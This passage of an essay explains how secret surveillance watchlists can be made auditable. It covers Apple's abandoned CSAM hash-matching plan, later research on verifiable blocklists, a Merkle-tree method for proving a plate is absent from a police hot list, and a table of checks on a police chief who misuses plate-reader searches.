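Apple designed a partial answer in 2021, for a plan to detect images of child sexual abuse among photos that iPhone users uploaded to its cloud storage. As Apple (2021) set it out, the plan had these steps:

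1. Child protection organisations turn known abuse images into perceptual hashes, short codes that stay the same when somebody resizes or crops a picture, and send the codes to Apple.
2. Apple keeps only codes that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied independently.
3. It encrypts the resulting list and builds it into the phone's operating system, which is identical worldwide.
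4. It publishes the list's root hash, the single fingerprint described earlier for Merkle trees, and users can compare it with the one on their own phone.
5. If about 30 of a user's photos match, Apple can decrypt small copies of those photos, and a human reviewer looks at them before anyone reports the user.

Matching root hashes would show that a user had the same list as everybody else, so Apple couldn't secretly give a dissident's phone a different one. An auditor could also confirm, without seeing any images, that the list held every code that both organisations had supplied and no others. An employee at one organisation who slipped in a political cartoon couldn't get it onto the list, because the other organisation wouldn't have it. The system would also miss any abuse image that only one organisation knew about.

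None of this proves that the entries are images of abuse. Apple couldn't check, because American law doesn't let it hold the images, and it openly assumed that a wrong entry might be added by mistake or under coercion. A bad entry could pass the test if the organisations copied from each other's lists or two governments worked together, and human reviewers were meant to catch it. Users would also have had to trust Apple to keep its promise to refuse government demands for other kinds of image, and trust researchers to notice if the phone's software didn't do what Apple described. *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* records that Apple postponed the plan after heavy criticism and later scrapped it.

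*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, Google, 2023) adds proof of who supplied each entry and a history that an auditor can reconstruct. A user whose file is wrongly blocked gets a proof that lets a judge or journalist verify the complaint without access to the list. The researchers accept that nothing can stop a supplier from adding a harmless item, and they assume that suppliers might cheat but don't want to be caught.

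*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three checks for systems like Apple's. Outside groups can certify that they approve the secret list. The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on it. Users eventually learn of false matches against their own files.

It may seem impossible to prove that something is missing from a list nobody can see. One common method, adapted here to number plates, works as follows:

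1. The police turn every plate on the hot list into a long code, using a secret key, so that outsiders can't work out the codes by trying every possible plate.
2. They sort the codes in order, build a Merkle tree from them and publish the root.
3. A driver asks about her plate. The police give her its code, with a proof that they used the right key.
4. They show her two neighbouring entries in the tree, one just below her code and one just above.

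Since the list is in order and nothing lies between the two neighbouring entries, her plate isn't on it. The only other thing she learns is two meaningless codes. An auditor has to confirm that the list is in order, because otherwise the police could have put her plate somewhere else on it.

The proof covers only the published list. She still has to trust that the cameras don't load a second one, unless they refuse any list whose root isn't in a witnessed log. The method also needs exact matches. Two photographs of the same face produce different templates, so for a face watchlist the police would have to run the proof on something fixed, such as a custody record number. They also can't offer the proof to everyone, because a wanted man who asked and got no proof would learn that he was on the list. A regulator could ask on people's behalf, perhaps by taking a list of journalists or recent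 complainants and requiring the force to prove that none of them was on the watchlist. The regulator wouldn't need to see the 17,000 names on it.

Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully settle whether a list deserves trust. Their certificate is only as trustworthy as the groups that sign it. A force could choose friendly groups, and a group that approved a list of 17,000 names in an afternoon would have checked very few of them.

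### A police chief who runs the system

The table is based on a hypothetical police chief who resembles Braselton's and administers the plate readers himself, as some chiefs do, according to The Washington Post. It compares what each measure would have done if he controlled it with what it would have done if someone outside his department did.

| Measure | The chief controls it | Someone outside controls it |
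|---|---|---|
| Second person approves each search | Neither: the approver works for him | Stopped him, probably after a few excuses |
| Typed case number | Neither | Exposed him, if the outsider checks the numbers |
| Plate must appear in the case file | Exposed him at best, through the false entries he would have to write | Stopped him, if he can't edit the file |
| Lockout after ten searches for a plate | Neither: he unlocks himself | Stopped him after about 20 searches |
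| Warrant that the software checks | Neither, if he can turn the check off | Stopped him, unless he lied to a judge |
| Scans deleted after seven days | Neither | Neither |
| Expiring list entries | Neither: he ran searches | Neither |
| Tamper-evident log | Neither, if only he reads it | Exposed him |
| Public log with names and plates | Neither, if he can refuse or redact the release | Exposed him, perhaps months later |
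| Notice to the car's owner | Neither, if he can mark searches confidential | Exposed him within days |
| Proofs about the hot list | Neither | Neither |

Nearly every measure that would have stopped the chief depends on someone he can't give orders to. In a small town, that could be the city manager, the county sheriff's office or a dispatcher in a neighbouring town. If a department ran 15 searches a day, an outsider would need about half an hour a day to approve them all. Checking the totals for each plate once a week would take less time, and a town clerk with no police training could see that the chief kept searching for the same car after midnight.

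A police chief shouldn't also be the system's administrator, because administrators can change settings as well as run searches. According to van Pelt, in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*, Flock has admitted that it wasn't logging changes to the settings that decide which agencies share data. If that is right, a chief could have given a friend at another agency access to his town's cameras and later removed it, and an outsider who read every search would not have seen him do it.

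A rule that chiefs may not hold search accounts would be cheaper still, and it would have stopped this chief unless he borrowed a login or ordered an officer to search for him. But it would be awkward in a five-person department where the chief also investigates burglaries. A town with a department that small may only be able to notify car owners of searches. Notification would not have prevented the first search, but Marci Bakely would have learned within days who was following her, and she would have had the evidence she lacked when she went to court.
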